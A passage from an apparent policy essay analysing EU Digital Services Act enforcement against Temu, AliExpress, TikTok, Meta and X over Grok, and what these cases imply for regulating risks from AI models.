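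The first fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, did not concern Articles 34 and 35. The second, €200 million for Temu in May 2026, was for a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace. When testers bought products from Temu for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. The decision didn't cover Temu's measures, but a company would struggle to tailor measures to risks it had underestimated.

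The largest fine, €550 million for AliExpress in July 2026, covered both duties. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the marketplace failed to take effective measures against illegal products. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, traders could evade its compliance checks by miscategorizing goods, and AliExpress had too few staff to catch them. Many illegal products stayed online for weeks after the company had detected them. AliExpress also relied on a single indicator that did not properly measure whether its system kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing.

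AliExpress chose measures that addressed the right risk, such as checks on whether traders had permission to sell a brand. The Commission objected that the measures didn't work. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the company called the decision disproportionate and said it invested substantial resources in reducing risks.

### TikTok's "not interested" button

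The case over TikTok's "For You" feed comes closest to being about a measure poorly matched to its risk. In November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on the "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but its algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Someone who watches a distressing video to the end and then presses the button may therefore keep getting similar ones.

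The button addresses the named risk but hardly affects the process that causes it. A risk scenario that followed a video from the first view to the next recommendation would probably have revealed this problem. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. That would change recommendations on every subject, so the best measure for this specific risk may be a broad one.

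TikTok can still respond before the Commission decides. If the findings stand, they will also matter to other large platforms with similar feeds, as Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*.

### Meta's scam advertisements

On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam ads, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote fake investments. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta had named the risk in each of its first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram, and the risk had stayed largely the same. The Commission also found that Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk.

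Meta rejects the findings. It says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't show how much risk remained. Suppose scammers post 100 million advertisements one year and Meta removes 90 million, then they post 200 million the next year and it removes 180 million. Its removals have doubled, but the number of advertisements it missed has also doubled, from 10 million to 20 million.

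### Grok and the missing assessment

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used the chatbot Grok on X to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not reached a decision by early December.

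None of X's three annual assessments mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The assessments did cover child sexual abuse material, but one rated its spread a "low risk item". They treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

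X had thus identified the general risk but not the scenario in which its own chatbot produced the material. A duty to tailor measures to identified risks can't fix this omission, because a company that leaves a feature out of its assessment hasn't identified any risks from it to address. The DSA is meant to prevent such omissions by requiring a new assessment before a company launches a risky function, but the company makes the initial judgement about whether the function is risky enough to need one.

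An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026 and applies whether or not a company has listed the risk. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. The ban makes it easier to prove a breach, but it came nearly a year after the scandal and covers only a harm that was by then widely recognised.

### What carries over to AI models?

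Platforms can observe many of the harms they are supposed to reduce. Suppose testers buy 200 toys from a marketplace and find that 60 are unsafe. After the marketplace introduces a new check, they buy another 200 and find that 30 are unsafe. Chance would very rarely produce a drop this large, so the check has probably helped, unless something else also changed.

The developer of the biology model could learn almost nothing about whether a safeguard works from four years without an attack. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, there is a 96% chance that four years will pass without one. With a safeguard that halves the risk, the chance is 98%. The Commission could use Meta's four annual assessments as evidence that the company's measures had failed, but four assessments of biological risk would not provide comparable evidence.

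The difference is smaller for common kinds of misuse. A company that runs its own model can look for fraud in conversations, count banned accounts and see whether banned users return. It loses most of this information once people can download the model and run it themselves.

Regulators can also test a safeguard before anyone suffers harm. The Commission assessed Temu's safeguards without waiting for a charger sold there to start a fire. The AI Office could similarly send a model dangerous biology requests and count how many it answers. However, an answer about a pathogen is only one step towards an attack, whereas a charger that fails a safety test is itself dangerous.

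An AI developer would repeat Temu's mistake if it copied its estimate of biological risk from a report on the whole industry. It would learn little about the risk from its own model, particularly if that model had unusual tools or fewer safeguards. The TikTok case suggests also testing whether another part of the system cancels out a measure. For example, rewarding a model for keeping users satisfied could weaken the effect of training it to refuse dangerous requests.

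The legal limits on platform rules transfer less well to AI. The AI Act has no equivalent of the ban on general monitoring duties, and AI developers already screen whole conversations with classifiers. The concern behind the ban still applies, because private chats can reveal at least as much about a person as public posts.

The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a platform has its own AI model. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the provider of a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties, because the DSA already covers the risks. The presumption doesn't hold if significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. After Grok, regulators have good reason to check that the platform's assessment mentions the model before they rely on the presumption.
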